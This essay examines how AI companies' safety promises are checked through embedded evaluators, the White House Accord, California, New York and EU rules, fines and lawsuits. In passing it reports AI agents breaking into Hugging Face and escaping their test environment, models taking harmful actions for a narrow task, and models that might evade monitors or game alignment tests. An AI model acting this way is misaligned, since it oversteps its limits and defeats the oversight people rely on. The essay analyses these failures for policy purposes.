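The company also gave two different explanations of the earlier break-ins. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked this back and that Amodei agreed the matter could have been handled better. The second explanation, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is much less comfortable for a company that sells the models, because it blames poor operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

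Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains more admissions of this kind. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had run its models without biological-weapon filters in 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also lowered its opinion of its own February assessment because of the gap. A security analyst's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out other lapses, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

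Anthropic's openness about its lapses is valuable, but it makes the company look worse than one that kept quiet. If a rival reports no lapses, readers cannot tell whether it had none, did not look for them, or decided not to mention them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also show little about whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model or how staff respond to an alarm.

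On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR desks, company equipment, and the employee-like access Amodei had promised. He had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

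Under these terms, Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material, but it cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, an AI company can end this arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

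These complaints are fair, and the one about authority is the most serious. The complaint about independence is harder to judge because almost everyone who understands frontier models has worked near the people who build them. METR's published findings are the best evidence on whether those ties have made it timid.

### What METR concluded

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

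On 20 October METR published a second review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part of the August report about misaligned models. The reviewers had less access than the six embedded staff and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

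Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

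The distinction matters because Anthropic's models are improving quickly. If a risk rating is low only because the current model isn't capable enough to get around weak safeguards, the rating could be wrong for the next model, and by METR's account Anthropic might not notice.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders read full reports, and a reason to be wary of redacted ones.

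METR's next assessment went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

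METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the real figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures matter for Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether progress is twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the new pace was really 3 and AI's share of the increase was the same, the pace without AI would have been 1.4, so AI made progress about 2.1 times as fast. METR's range of estimates therefore falls on both sides of the twofold threshold.

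In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. A company has good reasons not to reach that conclusion about its own models, so METR's willingness to publish it is evidence against the charge of timidity.

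The public still has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them, so readers can tell which findings rest on evidence they can't see.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations, each of which will study a particular question.

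| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
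| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

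OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more worrying, because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, long before the public hears that the model exists. The board committee will still receive the complete findings.

Apollo, an assessor, may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions.

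Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken and a published error would be unfair to the company. But the rule is least helpful when a company has kept poor records, a failing that an assessor should be able to report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees with a serious worry will start a conversation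 on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had dealt with METR.

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

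Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. It may do very useful safety research, but a firm whose main audience is an AI company's own researchers is not well placed to tell outsiders whether that company is safe.

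OpenAI does not need to cancel these pilots to be rid of the assessors. It can simply let them expire.

### The White House Accord

The American government responded to the summer's incidents with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, were not among the signatories.

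The two-page accord has four commitments, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
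- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should oversee all this and receive reports from both sets of checkers.

This is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett recommended, with an outsider in place of the internal auditor. It is a better plan for organising safety work than most of what the companies had. The first version had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

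The auditors have to be in place a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

There is also no penalty, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. For now, a company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an annoyed president. If the president does care, his annoyance would matter to firms that want the government's goodwill on chips, contracts and electricity.

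### Who checks the auditors

Avani Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow review of them, and then issue a favourable report. Two companies could both claim to have kept the same promise after reviews of very different quality.

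Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from the stricter requirements she proposes. Her objection is still right, as the autumn's arrangements illustrate. OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. Six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team could meet the commitment, but apparently so could a six-week study of selected tests.

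Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work. Disclosure would be easy and could start immediately. Qualifications are harder to set. The established audit firms know how to examine a company's controls, but few of them can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the research groups have the opposite problem. Desai accepts that neither background is enough alone.

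Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. A financial auditor can check whether a company has the cash it reports, but there is no settled method for checking whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may have learned only to do well on the tests.

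This limits what any auditor can certify, but an outsider can still verify that a company ran the tests it described, kept its monitors on, and didn't leave filters off for eleven months. Most of Anthropic's own lapses in the August report were of a kind that an outsider could check.

### Where a promise becomes a duty

California, Europe and New York have rules that go further than the accord. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for staff at AI companies. It describes New York's as similar to California's, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks.

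| Rules | Must a company follow its framework? | May it rewrite the framework? | Largest fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes important changes and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general |
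| The EU's AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if it signed the code | Yes, but it must explain the changes and send the new version to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the European code. Meta has not, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The code requires less public disclosure than the American laws do, because a company gives its full framework to the AI Office and may have to publish only a summary.

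All three let a company change its promises, but the European rules offer somewhat more protection because the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they change their promises.

A company also has some choice over which of its documents becomes binding. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its RSP. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Companies understandably don't want to be fined for missing an ambitious target, but if the state can enforce only the compliance framework, the RSP's more ambitious commitments are still just promises. California does separately require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk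 from internal use, normally every quarter.

The state laws might not last, either. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic and leaked in the autumn would have replaced significant parts of them with national rules. Amodei points out that Anthropic played a key part in getting SB 53 passed and argued for a stronger version.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The European code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also requires a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

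These limits are much shorter than the delays of 2026 but might not have prevented them. Most of California's categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceptively evades its developer's controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. A false police tip that ended up as spam would probably not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer case because the agents did escape their test environment, but lawyers could dispute whether they did so deceptively.

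California's reporting deadline also runs only from when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic could have reported its fourth break-in within a day of finding it, and the report would still have come seven months after the break-in. Such a deadline gives a company a small reason not to search its records too carefully, which a duty to monitor would remove.

Europe comes closest to requiring outside checks. Signatories of the code should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. They should also give the evaluators enough access and time, and the code recommends at least 20 business days. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which OpenAI released about a month after enforcement began. That gives the Commission a reason to ask whether evaluators had enough time, but it does not prove a breach, because the 20 days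 are a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer.

### How large the fines are

California's stricter tier covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, and New York's $3 million in about half an hour. A hundred violations in California would bring at most $100 million in fines, which is less than one day of OpenAI's revenue.

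The maximum European fine is much larger. Three percent of $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' worth. OpenAI's actual maximum would be lower for now, because the law uses the previous year's revenue and the company has grown quickly. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would worry a company in the middle of a launch more than a fine would.

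Even a small fine has some value, because a finding by a state attorney general would be public, official and hard to dismiss, unlike a critic's blog post. But the amount is too low to deter an executive who thinks breaking the framework would put the company a month ahead.

By early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the European Commission appeared to have announced a fine against a frontier AI company over its safety framework. California's law had been in effect for eleven months and European enforcement had begun four months earlier, a short time for such complex investigations. Companies would learn far more about which promises they have to keep from a first case than from the text of the law.

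### Customers, victims and investors

Private lawsuits could cost more. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball, citing Wired, reports that they accuse OpenAI of violating California's law against unauthorised access to computers and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If a court agrees, companies will have to pay for what their agents do, whether or not a safety framework covered it.

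Customers are in a weaker position. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its usual $1 million limit on penalties applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, for example by advertising a safeguard they do not run. However, it can usually fine a company only after the company breaks an earlier order. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

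Investors have the strongest legal claim. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement in the company's prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic has had a great many investors since 19 November, and the Associated Press reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If an important false statement about safety in its prospectus came to light and the shares fell to 10% below that price as a result, investors would lose about $8.1 billion, more than 8,000 times California's largest fine.

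That has not happened. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, so buyers in the offering had no loss to recover.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from its chatbots, according to a Reuters report cited by Duball. It added that its models' autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm through errors, misalignment or security failures. These warnings will make it difficult for investors who read them to complain later that they weren't told of the danger.

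Investor lawsuits therefore punish false statements of fact much more than missed goals. A company would be in serious trouble if it told shareholders it had tested a model when it had not. But if it missed safety goals after telling shareholders they were not binding, it would still have told the truth. The threat of these lawsuits discourages lying, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from anything investors might rely on.
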